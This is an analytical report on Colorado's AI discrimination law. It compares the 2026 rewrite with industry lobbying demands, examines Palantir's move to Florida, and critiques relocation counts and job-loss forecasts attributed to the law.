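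Rodriguez's change from ninety days to sixty was a modest gain for consumers, but sixty days is still more than eight times the seven days that TechNet had complained about in his 2025 bill. The signed law may also protect businesses more than the draft in one respect. Under the draft, as The Sum & Substance describes it, the attorney general could have asked a court to stop future violations during the ninety days. The signed law requires him to wait before bringing any enforcement action, except against knowing or repeat offenders.

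The signed law is stricter than the draft on one smaller point and easier on developers on another. The draft reportedly left contracts between developers and deployers alone, while the signed law voids clauses that make one company pay for the other's discrimination. The draft's disclosure duties reportedly applied to any developer that could reasonably expect its system to be used in consequential decisions. The signed law limits them to uses the developer intended, marketed or knows about.

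### The demands and the law

Two technology trade groups made the most detailed early demands. BSA (2024), the Business Software Alliance, proposed changes to the original bill in a letter to a Senate committee on 24 April 2024. Its members included Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, Salesforce and Workday. Chamber of Progress (2024) asked Polis on 10 May to veto the bill, mainly because of its disclosure requirements, and to strengthen existing civil-rights laws instead.

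In a second letter, the Chamber of Progress (2025) asked the task force for a delay and for sector-specific rules. The letter is dated December 2025, but the year should probably be 2024, because the task force finished its work in February 2025. Sealover reports in *Business leaders plead for changes in state’s new AI law* that other businesses told the task force the appeals process was "untenable".

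The table sets these demands, and those that business groups made in the 2025 sessions, against the 2026 law.

| Provision | What business groups wanted | The 2026 law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Reliance on existing civil-rights law | No separate duty | Won |
| Impact assessments | Start-ups and investors wanted them gone; BSA supported them | None required | Won by start-ups |
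| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | No duty to report | No duty to report | Won |
| Developer liability | No joint liability, and none for a customer's misuse | Developers answer for their own share when customers use a product as intended | Partly won |
| Exemptions | Fewer start-ups and low-risk products covered | More exemptions by type of product and sector, none by size | Partly won |
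| Appeals | Narrower right | Human review where commercially reasonable | Partly won |
| Right to cure | Time to fix violations | Sixty days, until 2030 | Partly won |
| Private lawsuits | No new right to sue | No new right to sue | Won, as in 2024 |
| Start date | January 2027 or later | 1 January 2027 | Won |
| Rule-making | Clear statute without broad rules | Attorney general must write rules | Lost |

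Business groups won outright on half of the provisions and partly on most of the rest. But BSA had not asked for one of their biggest wins, the end of impact assessments. In 2024 it praised the assessments as "an important tool for fostering accountability" and said both developers and deployers should carry them out.

BSA's letter is consistent with Rodriguez's 2026 statement that venture capitalists and start-ups objected most to the assessments. Burrows, the venture capitalist in the work group, told the Post that the 2024 law was full of "massive, unnecessary and pointless burdens on businesses". Large software companies may also have found it easy to praise assessments they already carried out, and seen no reason to defend them once smaller companies attacked them. Either way, the companies with the most money had supported the assessments in writing, so this change is a poor example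 of big technology companies buying the text they wanted.

BSA asked legislators to strike the duty to report discrimination, arguing that a developer may have no continuing relationship with its customers and that one customer's misuse is little evidence of misuse by others. Legislators kept the duty in the 2024 law but dropped it in the 2026 law. In a June 2024 letter, Governor Polis, Attorney General Weiser and Senator Rodriguez had also proposed replacing advance disclosure with investigations after something went wrong.

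Exemptions in the 2026 law vary by industry. The law does not cover spell-checkers, spam filters, simple spreadsheets or general chatbots whose terms forbid their use in consequential decisions. Insurers that already follow Colorado's rules on algorithms count as complying, and lenders can use the notices they send under federal law if those notices contain the required information. Small software companies get no comparable relief. Zweifel-Keegan notes that the law applies to organisations of any size, including non-profits, while California's rules exempt many smaller businesses.

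Developers' partial win on liability also has a drawback for them. Under the statute, a developer "may be held liable" in a discrimination case over a decision its product influenced. If a renter sues a software company, that wording makes it harder for the company to argue that laws written for landlords and employers do not apply to it, although it would owe only its own share of the damages.

The fact that business groups got what they asked for is weak evidence that they caused it, particularly when the governor, the attorney general and the state's schools wanted some of the same things. The best candidate for a change that industry won against officials' wishes is the absence of any requirement that developers test for discrimination. Weiser had wanted developers to do such work, and Rodriguez told the podcast *Colorado Chamber Office Hours* that he had too. Rodriguez hoped the threat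 of liability would persuade companies to test their products anyway. He also said he had not written the bill to satisfy the federal government, which leaves the bargaining in the work group as the most likely reason the requirement disappeared.

Some large companies had helped write an early version of the 2024 law, which other companies later attacked as too expensive. In testimony filed alongside BSA's letter, the Center for Democracy and Technology said that key parts of the 2024 bill matched model legislation from Workday "almost verbatim". The Connecticut working group behind the original text had four industry representatives and none from unions or civil-rights groups.

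### The hearing of 5 May 2026

The two sides at the Senate committee hearing were not simply business against consumers. The table lists the witnesses who took a side, according to the Colorado General Assembly's record.

| | In support | Seeking amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Business, health care and schools | Colorado Technology Association (two witnesses), Colorado Hospital Association, Colorado Association of School Executives, American College of Emergency Physicians | Colorado Chamber of Commerce, Consumer Data Industry Association, American Innovators Network |
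| Labour, consumer and advocacy groups | ACLU of Colorado, Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition (two witnesses), Community Economic Defense Project, Colorado Consumer Health Initiative, Colorado Education Association | Communications Workers of America Local 7799, Boulder Area Labor Council, Consumer Reports, Data & Society, Towards Justice, Women's Foundation of Colorado |
| Speaking for themselves | Michelle Dally | Jed Brown |

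Advocates split partly because only some of them had served on the work group. The ACLU, the Community Economic Defense Project and the Consumer Health Initiative had helped negotiate the draft, and all three supported the bill. Furman had also helped negotiate it but still asked for amendments.

Government Technology's *Colorado AI Group Reveals Its Approved Policy Guidelines* counts more than fifty civil society organisations that supported Rodriguez's August 2025 bill. The bill dropped yearly impact assessments in exchange for joint liability, but in 2026 the advocates got neither.

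They did keep what Rodriguez had called his "core values". He told Colorado Public Radio in March that people should have access to the decision and a chance to correct it (republished by KUNC as *AI policy group makes recommendations*, 2026). The renter can still find out about the score and have the incorrect eviction record removed.

Some advocates had also disliked parts of the 2024 law that the new one removes. The Center for Democracy and Technology warned in 2024 that existing civil-rights law could be confused or weakened by a separate definition of algorithmic discrimination, with its own exceptions and a presumption in favour of companies that followed certain steps. The 2026 law has no such presumption and states that complying with it is no defence to a claim under another law. Losing the duty of reasonable care may therefore matter less to a lawyer who brings discrimination cases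 than to a renter who has no lawyer and would have relied on companies to look for bias before anyone complained.

Advocates also had less reason to oppose the deal because enforcement of the 2024 law was suspended. Defeating the new bill would have preserved stronger duties, but nobody could have enforced them for the time being. The People's Alliance for Responsible Technology, a coalition of labour and civic groups, said it was "cautiously optimistic" because the bill offered a way to hold companies accountable. Titone, who had warned in 2025 that companies would seek repeal, was a House sponsor of the replacement from the day it was introduced.

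### Business groups claim a good year

Rodriguez spoke about the bill differently to different audiences. On the Chamber's podcast, he called it "more just like a notice bill" and said he felt comfortable because nobody had got everything they wanted. Days later, he complained to the committee about the money behind it. When the session ended, he listed it among the year's achievements as "nation-leading legislation".

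The Sum & Substance's *2026 Colorado legislative analysis* (2026) reports that legislators killed or scaled back nearly every bill that business strongly opposed, and that the AI rewrite drew the widest praise. It also reports that AI companies had been holding off investment or leaving the state, but doesn't name any. Peetz was more restrained, telling the podcast that more businesses could now say the bill was "slightly better than 205" (the 2024 law).

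Business groups also defeated or softened bills on prices at airports and sports arenas, medical debt, rat poison and work in extreme heat. This complicates Rodriguez's explanation, because AI companies had little reason to spend money on those bills. The same article gives much of the credit to Polis, who threatened vetoes in his last session as governor, and to legislators worried about losing jobs. Lobbying may have added to those worries. But if the AI law changed for the same reasons as the other bills, spending by AI companies was probably not the decisive reason. Business groups also lost some fights that year, including one over a law that makes it easier to disqualify biased arbitrators.

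Even with the new laws, Furman expected it to take "a couple of years" for Colorado to improve in national business rankings.

### The argument moves to the attorney general's rules

The 2026 law left several disputed questions for the attorney general's rules, and both sides took their arguments to the rulemaking. Besides the twelve-month grace period, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in comments Crenshaw wrote for the 26 October hearing, asks the attorney general to estimate compliance costs and to treat violations as "knowing" or "repeated" only when they are systemic or a company has left them uncorrected. Limiting those terms would let more companies use the right to cure.

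The most important disagreement is about when a score "materially influences" a decision. Suppose the property manager sees the renter's score of 41, then calls her last landlord, hears that she paid late and turns her down. The draft rules presume that the score influenced the refusal, because it concerned her, the manager looked at it and it matched the outcome. The manager can rebut this by showing that they independently reviewed substantial information. Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation and penalises accurate software, since a careful reviewer will often agree with an accurate score.

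The objection is logically sound, but without some presumption the attorney general would have to prove what the manager was thinking. The Center for Democracy and Technology raised this problem in 2024, warning that companies always say a human has the final word, even if that human just accepts the computer's recommendation. Crenshaw also wants the rules to exclude programs that apply fixed cut-offs chosen by people. The law would then not cover a program that rejected everyone earning less than three times the rent.

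The draft would make the property manager name the sources of the renter's data, including particular courts and data brokers. Crenshaw calls this "operationally infeasible" and would let companies list categories, such as public records. He argues that the statute would not mention categories if it required every name. But the statute requires "types, categories, and sources", and "sources" would add little if categories were enough. "Public records" would also not help the renter much if her file contains someone else's eviction, because she needs to know which court or broker to write to.

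He also wants companies to be allowed to withhold the score itself, because people might use scores to work out how a model operates. He wants companies to have forty-five days instead of fifteen to answer certain requests for data that other companies hold. Technology, banking and other business groups made similar complaints about the timetable and conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

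The privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay asked for stronger rules. They called the draft a positive step, but Kara Williams, an EPIC lawyer, told the hearing that many of the draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". As of early December there was no sign of final rules.

Business groups are still asking for delays, which makes their earlier requests weaker evidence against the 2024 law. Chamber of Progress asked for more time when companies still had over a year to prepare, and the U.S. Chamber is asking again now that the law requires much less. Some business groups would probably have asked for a delay whatever the law required. The current request is better justified, though, because companies may see the final rules only weeks before they have to follow them.

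Business groups' specific objections deserve more weight than their requests for time, and those objections have changed. In May 2024 Chamber of Progress wanted a veto. In October 2026 the U.S. Chamber quoted the new statute approvingly and accused the attorney general of going beyond it. That suggests the earlier complaints were partly about particular duties and not just about being regulated. A founder considering Colorado in 2027 will still hear business groups call its AI rules unworkable, but the complaints will be about the names of data brokers instead of yearly impact assessments.

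## Palantir's move from Denver to Florida

Palantir is the one company that critics of the 2024 law regularly name as having left Colorado, and the open letter that Polis signed also cites its departure. The company sells data-analysis software to armies, government agencies and large businesses. On 17 February 2026 it announced on X: "We have moved our headquarters to Miami, Florida." The new address was a co-working space in Aventura, about 17 miles north of downtown Miami, according to Bloomberg Law's *Palantir Decamps to Miami Co-Working Space in Surprise Move* (2026).

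Palantir gave no reason for the move, and Miami Herald's *Anti-ICE protests were a ‘risk factor’ for tech firm that just moved* reports that the company did not answer when reporters asked for one. Polis said that nobody had notified him and that he did not know what the announcement meant.

It was unclear how many employees would move and whether the Denver offices would stay open, so estimates of Colorado's loss vary widely. The Common Sense Institute, a Colorado research group, calculated that if 724 staff relocated, the state would lose 544 people and $106 million a year in gross domestic product, according to the Denver Gazette editorial *Palantir's exit is Colorado's wake-up call*.

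Vanessa Rutledge of the Independence Institute, a free-market think tank in Denver, estimated that Palantir had only 250 to 400 employees in Colorado. In Complete Colorado's *Palantir’s sudden exit indicates trouble ahead for Colorado*, she calculated that those employees would pay between $1.8 million and nearly $3 million a year in state income tax.

Both estimates describe what Colorado would lose if everyone left. A co-working space suggests a smaller move, at least at first. If 50 people earning $165,000 each had gone to Florida and the rest had stayed, Colorado would have lost about $363,000 a year in income tax. Palantir's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report it filed on 5 May, still used the Aventura address.

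### The Colorado sentence in the annual report

The claim that the AI law drove Palantir out rests mainly on the company's annual report for 2025, *Form 10-K*, which became public on the day of the announcement. On the cover, Palantir gives Aventura as its head office and 17th Street in Denver as its former address. The sentence about Colorado's AI law is on page 43, in a list of risk factors about fifty pages long.

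Palantir's mention of Colorado's law is part of a general warning that breaking laws or contracts could harm the business. Palantir first mentions the European Union's AI Act, which it expects to impose "onerous obligations". It then says Colorado has passed a bill "introducing state-level oversight of 'high-risk' AI systems" that "mirrors language and several provisions" of the European law. Next it mentions AI laws in other states, "notably California, Utah, and Texas", and then voluntary AI safety commitments that governments have encouraged companies to make, some of which Palantir has signed.

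After this list, Palantir warns that "compliance with such obligations may be difficult, onerous, and costly". The warning covers the European law, the laws of all the listed states and the promises Palantir chose to make. The passage does not mention the move to Florida. Florida is not on the list, which is consistent with the idea that Palantir was looking for a state without such laws, but most other states are not on it either.

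### How a warning became a reason

US public companies must tell investors about risks that could hurt their business. TipRanks' *Palantir Technologies (PLTR) Risk Analysis*, a page on an investment website, counted 81 such risk factors in one of Palantir's 2025 reports. Companies have good reason to list too many, because shareholders may sue if a company leaves out a danger it knew about. Listing a risk does not commit a company to act on it. Palantir's annual report also warns that an earthquake could disrupt its operations in the San Francisco Bay Area, but this does not mean that it plans to close them.

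Commentators linked Colorado's AI law to Palantir's decision to leave Denver, but Palantir did not give the law as its reason. A law can be a real burden, and a company can be right to warn investors about it, even if the law is not why the company moved.

The property news outlet The Real Deal wrote in an early report, *Palantir moves HQ to Miami from Denver, boosting Magic City’s AI industry*, that Palantir was leaving "ahead of" new AI rules and "following" protests. The timing was accurate, and the outlet added that the law did not target Palantir directly.

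A week after the announcement, the Common Sense Institute wrote that Palantir had "cited proposed Colorado AI policy as a reason for its exit". Palantir had cited the law only as a risk, and it was no longer just proposed, since Polis had signed it 21 months earlier. The Denver Gazette repeated the institute's claim and described the law as part of Palantir's "calculus for leaving". It also quoted the words "difficult, onerous, and costly" right after the comparison between Colorado and Europe, but left out California, Utah, Texas and the voluntary commitments, so the complaint appeared to be mainly about Colorado.

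Rutledge went further, writing that Palantir "made no bones about what prompted the move" and citing the Colorado sentence as proof. A reader who saw only that sentence would not know it came from a long list of possible dangers.

By May, a more careful version of the claim had reached a national audience. Summarising The Wall Street Journal's report, PYMNTS wrote that Palantir had "cited the looming AI law as a potential business burden". This describes the filing fairly, but it comes straight after the statement that "some departures have already occurred", in an article about regulation driving start-ups away. Readers would naturally assume that the burden caused Palantir's move.

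### Comparing the filings

Palantir's annual report for 2024, which it filed while it was staying in Denver, could help test the claim. If the Colorado sentence was already there, it could hardly have signalled a departure. If Palantir added it a year later, the case for a link would be slightly stronger, although its lawyers might have added it only because the law was due to start in June 2026. Neither The Denver Gazette nor Rutledge compared the two reports, so their articles don't establish whether the warning was new.

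Palantir's reports from after the law's repeal would be hard to use as evidence of why the company moved. It filed its quarterly report of 5 May nine days before Polis signed the replacement. Reports from later in 2026 could show whether Palantir kept the warning about Colorado, but its lawyers would have had grounds to keep it all year, because the repeal takes effect only on 1 January 2027 and the 2026 law also regulates software that companies use in important decisions. Removing the warning would show only that they had updated the list.

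### What the law would have required of Palantir

The law's main duties applied only to AI systems used in consequential decisions, such as who gets a loan, and much of what Palantir sells has other uses, such as predicting when a pump will fail. Palantir names car factory workers, oil and gas technicians, supply-chain managers and special forces among its users. Government customers provided 54% of the company's $4.5 billion in revenue in 2025. Its best-known government work in Denver, helping to find people for deportation, does not appear to be on the law's list of consequential decisions.

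The law could have reached more of Palantir's commercial business. The company has partnerships in insurance and health care and may sell more to banks. Its Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP) connects a customer's data to language models made by other companies and lets the customer build AI agents with them. Palantir tells investors that customers use data for decisions "with significant implications for individuals", and that its products include ways for people to apply their own judgement. Including human judgement would not have been enough to avoid the 2024 law, which covered systems that assisted a human decision.

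Suppose a hospital in Pueblo used AIP to build a program that ranked patients for treatment at a specialist clinic. The hospital would probably have been the deployer. It is less clear whether Palantir would have been the developer, because the hospital would have built the program itself, using Palantir's tools and another company's model. But Palantir often sends engineers to work alongside customers. If they had built the ranking program, Palantir would more clearly have been its developer, with all of a developer's duties.

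Palantir would have had these duties in Aventura as well as in Denver, because the law applied to any company doing business in Colorado. It could have avoided them only by no longer supplying covered products for use in the state, which it could have done without moving its headquarters.

If Palantir used AI to screen its own job applicants, moving jobs to Florida might have left it with fewer rejected Colorado applicants to answer, but changing its headquarters address while the jobs stayed in Denver would not have.

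The law might also have brought Palantir some business. The company sells tools for testing AI systems, reducing bias and controlling how customers use AI. It tells investors that its products help customers comply with the European law. A Colorado hospital that had to complete a yearly impact assessment might have wanted similar help.

Palantir may still have left because it disliked the law. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, warned the United States against copying Europe's approach in an interview covered by Fox Business' *Palantir CEO warns US against Europe's AI regulation path*. Palantir had compared Colorado's law to the European one. An executive with those views might prefer another state even if moving saved his company no compliance work.

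But Karp has been willing to criticise such laws in public, which makes Palantir's silence about Colorado harder to explain. Palantir was also missing from the lobbying lists for 2024 and spring 2025, so if it left because of the law, it had made little visible effort to change it.

### Other reasons to leave Denver

Protests better explain why Palantir might have wanted to leave Denver in particular. Over the previous year, activists had organised many demonstrations there against its work for the Israeli military and for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations. In April 2025 ICE agreed to pay Palantir $30 million to develop ImmigrationOS, software for tracking people and targeting them for immigration enforcement. On 31 January 2026, less than three weeks before the announcement, demonstrators at the company's Denver offices chanted "Palantir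 out of Denver".

Palantir also lists protests as a risk factor, but that alone is no stronger evidence of why it moved than its warning about the AI law. However, the Miami Herald found that Palantir had strengthened the protest warning since its 2024 annual report. Both reports mentioned public protests, but only the newer one connected them to higher operating expenses and possible lawsuits.

Florida also gives the authorities more power over demonstrators. A 2021 state law broadened the definition of a riot and raised the penalties for people at certain demonstrations that block traffic. The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a group that tracks such laws, listed three Florida statutes that restrict protest and none in Colorado. Thomas Kennedy, a Miami activist, told the Herald that organising there was also difficult because few people walk or use public transport and there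 are few good places to gather.

Moving its headquarters would not have ended all the pressure on Palantir. If the Denver offices stayed open, activists could keep protesting outside them. On 4 February 2026, the New York City Comptroller's *Letter to Palantir Technologies Requesting Third-Party Human Rights Risk Assessment* (2026) also asked the independent members of Palantir's board to commission an outside review of its work for ICE and the rest of the Department of Homeland Security. The comptroller could make the same request of a company based in Florida.

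Palantir's previous move gives the protest explanation more support. In 2020 the company left Palo Alto, California, for Denver after demonstrations against its ICE contracts, and activists held a "farewell party" at its old offices. In a letter that year, Karp complained about the culture of Silicon Valley's "engineering elite". He has described Colorado as "sane and pleasant". That move shows that Palantir would leave a state whose politics and culture it disliked, even without an AI law. But the company faced protests in Denver too, so its executives had reason to doubt that another move would end them.

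J.J. Ament, president of the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce, said Palantir had come to Colorado for "lower costs and a friendlier environment". He called its departure and the state's falling competitiveness rankings a "wake up call", according to Complete Colorado. He did not mention AI regulation in the remarks quoted there, although his chamber had lobbied on the state's AI law.

### Why Florida

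Peter Thiel, Palantir's co-founder and chairman, had business ties to Miami before Colorado passed its AI law. His venture capital firm, Founders Fund, opened an office there in 2021, and his investment firm, Thiel Capital, followed in 2025, according to The Real Deal. These offices help explain why Palantir chose Miami over other cities, but they are weaker evidence about why it left Denver when it did, since Founders Fund had already been in Miami for about five years.

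Lower taxes are another possible attraction. Florida has no state income tax on individuals, while Colorado's rate is 4.4%. An executive with $10 million in taxable income could save $440,000 a year by becoming a Florida resident, but that saving depends mainly on where he lives and works, not on where his employer has its headquarters. The company itself may have had less to gain, since Rutledge described its corporate taxes across all the states as "relatively modest". The Miami Herald also linked technology founders' home purchases in South Florida to a proposed tax on billionaires, but that proposal was in California.

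Florida also makes it easier for companies to stop employees from leaving for competitors. Colorado strengthened its limits on non-compete agreements in 2022 and 2025, while a 2025 Florida law made them easier to enforce, according to Jacobin's *Palantir’s Move to Florida Is About Keeping Workers Trapped*. Palantir was suing former employees who had started a technology company, accusing them of breaking non-compete agreements and stealing confidential documents.

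Florida's non-compete law would be a more practical reason to move than Colorado's AI law. The state rules that govern an employment contract can depend on where the employer is based and where the employee works, so moving could give Palantir more control over some of its staff. But employees who kept working in Denver might still have Colorado's protections, and moving would not necessarily help with a dispute that began earlier. Jacobin shows that Palantir uses non-compete agreements and could benefit from Florida's law, but quotes no one at the company saying that this was why it moved.

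John Boyd, a Florida consultant who advises companies on where to locate, told the Miami Herald that Florida's pro-business policies were attracting companies and that the arrival of other businesses and billionaires added to its appeal. Both attractions would apply to Palantir whether or not Colorado had an AI law.

The protests give Palantir a stronger reason to leave Denver than the AI law does, and Thiel's offices help explain why it chose Miami, though this is an inference from timing and circumstances. The AI law may have added to executives' dislike of Colorado, but Palantir would still have had to obey it for Colorado customers after moving, and many other states had no comparable law.

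### No second company

None of these accounts names another company that left Colorado for Florida because of the AI law. PYMNTS names only Palantir as having already left. The Real Deal lists three other companies, none from Colorado, that had recently chosen South Florida for a headquarters or regional base: Trinity Investments, a private equity firm from Honolulu that kept an office there; GFL Environmental, a waste company from Ontario; and Flying Tiger Copenhagen, a Danish retailer.

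## What the counts of departing companies and the job forecasts show

In The Colorado Sun, Kyle Shannon, the Denver founder who blamed the 2024 law for a technology exodus, cited a list of companies that had left Colorado or invested elsewhere. He also cited a forecast that the law put 30,000 jobs and $5.5 billion of the state's gross domestic product (GDP) at risk by 2030. Hardly any of the listed companies work in AI, and the forecast relies on a number from a study of European start-ups.

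### What the relocation tracker counts

The list is the Colorado Chamber Foundation's *2025 Relocations Tracker*, which came out in April 2026 and covers 2019 to 2025. Staff searched news reports, company press releases, federal securities filings and the layoff notices that employers send to the state, according to the foundation's *New Report Tracks Colorado Company Relocations, Lost Opportunities to Other States*. When they found no job figure, they sometimes estimated headcount from commercial databases such as ZoomInfo. They counted 98 companies and 13,607 jobs.

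In *Report says 98 businesses have left Colorado since 2019*, Draplin (2026) described all 98 as having moved out of state. The foundation's list has 99 entries because the drug manufacturer AGC Biologics appears twice, and the foundation classes only 54 of them as having left completely. Another 33 kept some presence in Colorado, and 12 were lost bids, in which Colorado had hoped to attract an organisation that chose another state.

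Some of the 54 did not move. Schumann explains in *She moved her company to Colorado* that three are Nebraska electricity providers that gave notice to leave a Colorado-based power supplier. Three more are health insurers that stopped doing business in Colorado in 2023, and the foundation gives no destination for them.

The jobs figure is even less accurate as a count of jobs that Colorado lost. The lost bids contribute 2,275 of the 13,607 jobs, and another 3,980 come from five companies that kept a presence in Colorado but chose to expand elsewhere. Together, these two groups make up 46% of the total, and most were jobs that companies planned or created in other states. Boom Supersonic, the Denver jet maker, accounts for 2,400 of them because it expanded in Greensboro, North Carolina.

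The Colorado Sun found that several entries were not simple departures. Leprino Foods, a Denver cheesemaker, closed an ageing plant in California and moved the work to Texas. The solar company Meyer Burger dropped its plan for a Colorado Springs factory after a major customer went bankrupt, and a year later it closed its whole US operation. Techstars, which invests in start-ups, moved its headquarters to New York in 2024 to be closer to funding. A co-founder who lives in Boulder has since returned as chief executive, and the company is restarting its Boulder programme.

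The tracker also leaves out arrivals. Polis's administration replied that 160 companies had chosen Colorado since 2019 under its main tax incentive and would create 42,767 jobs, according to Axios' *Colorado is losing companies to rival states, report finds*. Those jobs are projections, and some of the companies might have come without the incentive, so subtracting one total from the other would not show whether Colorado gained or lost jobs from company moves.

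### Two AI companies

Only two of the 98 companies, Arturo and Veritone, are clearly AI businesses. Arturo analyses images of property for insurers, and Veritone sells AI software for media, hiring and government. Both moved their headquarters after Polis signed the 2024 law. Five others sell software, but four of those cases date from 2019 and 2020. The fifth is LogRhythm, a cybersecurity company that moved its headquarters to California in July 2024.

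The foundation added notes to some entries explaining the circumstances or the company's reasons, and none mentions the AI law. Six of the notes for 2025 cite regulation, new laws or a better business climate elsewhere. They include three for the Nebraska electricity providers, one for the Denver developer Koelbel, which complained about building rules, and one for the defence technology firm Orion Edge, which praised Tampa's business climate.

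In the sixth, for the health products company Desert Harvest, the stated reason is that new laws made it unfeasible to stay. Schumann reports that Heather Florio, who runs the company, was talking about tax thresholds, not the AI law. She said the thresholds would double the company's taxes.

Arturo went to Utah and Veritone to California, which both have AI laws of their own. Veritone sells hiring software, which the 2024 law would have covered. In its annual report for 2025, it lists the Colorado law, "various laws in California" and the European Union's AI Act among the rules that might affect its business. Like Palantir, Veritone could not have escaped the Colorado law just by moving. It already had 102 employees in California, and its financial problems were more urgent than the law. It lost $111.7 million in 2025 and warned of "substantial doubt" about whether it could stay in business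 for another year.

Texas was the most common destination in the tracker, with 21 companies, followed by California with 10. Six of those 10 chose California after the Colorado law passed, including True Anomaly, a space company that wanted the region's mix of start-up and aerospace experience. California would be an odd choice for companies mainly looking for fewer rules. Texas fits that motive better, though it also offers cheaper land and a large workforce.

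The foundation's staff do not single out the AI law. Cynthia Eveleth-Havens, the Chamber's chief strategy officer, told Schumann that the problem was the volume of regulation, not any one rule. In a 2025 Chamber survey, 37% of employers named regulatory burden as a primary concern, and 26% said they were choosing to invest in other states, up from 17% a year earlier. These answers are stronger evidence than the tracker is that regulation affects investment. However, they come from a group that campaigns for less regulation, and they do not separate the AI law from wage, energy or building rules.

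The Chamber also calls Colorado the sixth most regulated state, a ranking based on how often words such as "shall" and "must" appear in states' administrative codes. The AI law was a statute with no rules in force, so it would have added nothing to the count.

### The increase began before the law passed

The tracker shows an increase, but it began before Polis signed the law in May 2024. There are 14 entries for 2019, then 9, 10, 6 and 11 for the next four years, 22 for 2024 and 27 for 2025. The average was about 11 a year from January 2019 to April 2024 and 24 a year from May 2024 to the end of 2025. However, 9 of the 2024 entries are from January to April, a rate of 27 a year, so the difference between the two averages doesn't show that the law increased departures.

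| Period | Months | Entries | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 to December 2023 | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| January to April 2024 | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| May 2024 to December 2025 | 20 | 40 | 24 |

The table omits one 2024 entry that has no month. Before the law passed, the rate had already reached 24 moves a year, and it stayed there afterwards. The law can hardly have caused the eight earlier moves. The dates show no increase that began with the law, although eight is a small number and the rate might have fallen again without it.

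Part of the increase may also come from how staff found the cases, because a local newspaper story about a small company's move is easier to find after six months than after six years. Staff documented at least one old case years later, since the foundation's source for a January 2019 move is a company filing from 2023. They wrote explanatory notes for 22 of the 27 entries for 2025 but only 6 of the 50 for 2019 to 2023, which suggests that they knew more about recent moves and probably missed more of the older ones.

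Mergers and acquisitions also inflate the 2025 figure, accounting for five of that year's departures. Removing those five, along with the three Nebraska electricity providers and the repeat entry for AGC Biologics, leaves 18 cases. That is still more than the total for any year before 2024, mergers included, so better detection and mergers may not explain the whole increase. Other possible causes are taxes, slow building permits and the high cost of living, all of which business leaders complained about.

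### Why the number of headquarters fell

The foundation separately counted public companies headquartered in Colorado, using federal securities filings. The number fell from 174 in 2022 to 166 in 2023, 146 in 2024 and 140 in 2025. Over those three years, Colorado gained 36 headquarters and lost 70.

A headquarters can disappear from this count without moving, because the company may merge with another, go bankrupt, return to private ownership or stop filing reports. An acquisition can also cause a move. The energy company Sitio Royalties moved its headquarters from Colorado to Midland, Texas, in 2025 because of one. A new stock market listing can add a headquarters to the count even if no company has moved to the state.

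The foundation does not separate these causes, but its tracker suggests that only a minority of the losses were moves. Colorado lost 29 public-company headquarters in 2024. The tracker lists only ten headquarters relocations that year, and some of those were not public companies, such as the Augustine Institute, a Catholic organisation. So at least 19 of the 29 losses were mergers, delistings, other exits or moves missing from the tracker.

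National figures also make it unlikely that all 29 companies moved to another state. The property firm CBRE identified 40 headquarters relocations between states nationwide in 2024, according to the Texas Comptroller of Public Accounts. If all 29 had moved, Colorado would account for nearly three-quarters of that total, though CBRE may have missed small companies.

The consultancy Vega Economics used the same kind of federal data to study California, but followed each company by its tax number to see where it went. It found that California had lost a net 70 headquarters by the end of 2021. A similar study of Colorado could show how many of its 70 lost headquarters moved and how many disappeared in mergers. That study would also need to compare Colorado with the whole country, since a national fall in the number of public companies would reduce most states' totals.

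### Where the 30,000 jobs come from

The forecast Shannon cited comes from *Unintended Costs* (Young, McKennie and Hereford, 2025), a study by the Common Sense Institute, the Colorado research group that also estimated the cost of Palantir's move. The institute published it on 20 August 2025, the day before the special session opened. The study estimates what would happen if the 2024 law took effect unchanged. It uses a model of the state economy from the company REMI to calculate how a change in one industry's costs or investment would spread to others.

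Young and colleagues took their figure for how much investment the law would deter from *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018), not from the model. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, took effect in May 2018. According to Young and colleagues, the paper's lowest estimate was a 17% fall in weekly venture investment.

The estimate for 2026 started with expected growth of $28 billion in Colorado's GDP. It assumed $10,426 of venture investment for every $1 million of GDP, or about $292 million. A 17% cut would remove about $50 million of that. With losses of this kind included, the model projected 328 fewer jobs in Colorado in 2030 than there would otherwise have been.

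The same European paper reported a 39.6% fall in the average amount raised per deal. Using that figure instead, Young and colleagues got 764 missing jobs, a result they called "more likely". They then applied a 40% cut to the growth of Colorado's entire technology sector, which raised the total to 30,359.

| What the law would cut, by assumption | Size of cut | Missing jobs in 2030 | Missing GDP in 2030 |
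|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in venture investment | 17% | 328 | $61 million |
| Growth in venture investment | 39.6% | 764 | $143 million |
| Growth of the whole technology sector | 40% | 30,359 | $5.5 billion |

The last step multiplies the "more likely" result by about 40, and the European study does not support it. The study found a 40% fall in the money start-ups raise per deal, which does not show that growth would fall by 40% across an industry that also includes large, established companies. Most of what Colorado's technology companies sell has nothing to do with deciding who gets a job or a flat, so most of the law's duties would not have applied to it.

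The estimated number of missing jobs is also proportional to how much the law is assumed to cut the technology sector's growth. Assuming a 10% cut instead of 40% would give roughly 7,600 missing jobs. A 1% cut would give about 760, almost the same as the result that Young and colleagues considered more likely.

The study also includes a more direct estimate, which assumes that the law would slow the growth of AI-related jobs by 5%, 10% or 15%. Even the 15% slowdown gave 8,206 missing jobs across the economy, about a quarter of the headline figure. In every version, the missing jobs are ones that Colorado would not have added by 2030, not existing jobs that companies would cut or move, although the study's summary calls them "job losses".

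The summary also mistakenly reports $8.9 billion in lost personal income. In the body of the study, that amount is lost business sales, and lost personal income is $4.1 billion. The study also leaves out most effects on consumers, so it assigns no value to a wrongly rejected renter's chance to correct her record.

### How assumptions became predictions

A second forecast from the same study concerns organisations that use AI. Young and colleagues assumed the law would raise production costs by 1% in finance, housing, health care, education, insurance and legal services. Their model then projected about 40,000 fewer jobs in 2030 than without the law. They called 1% "highly conservative", but chose it partly because they had little data.

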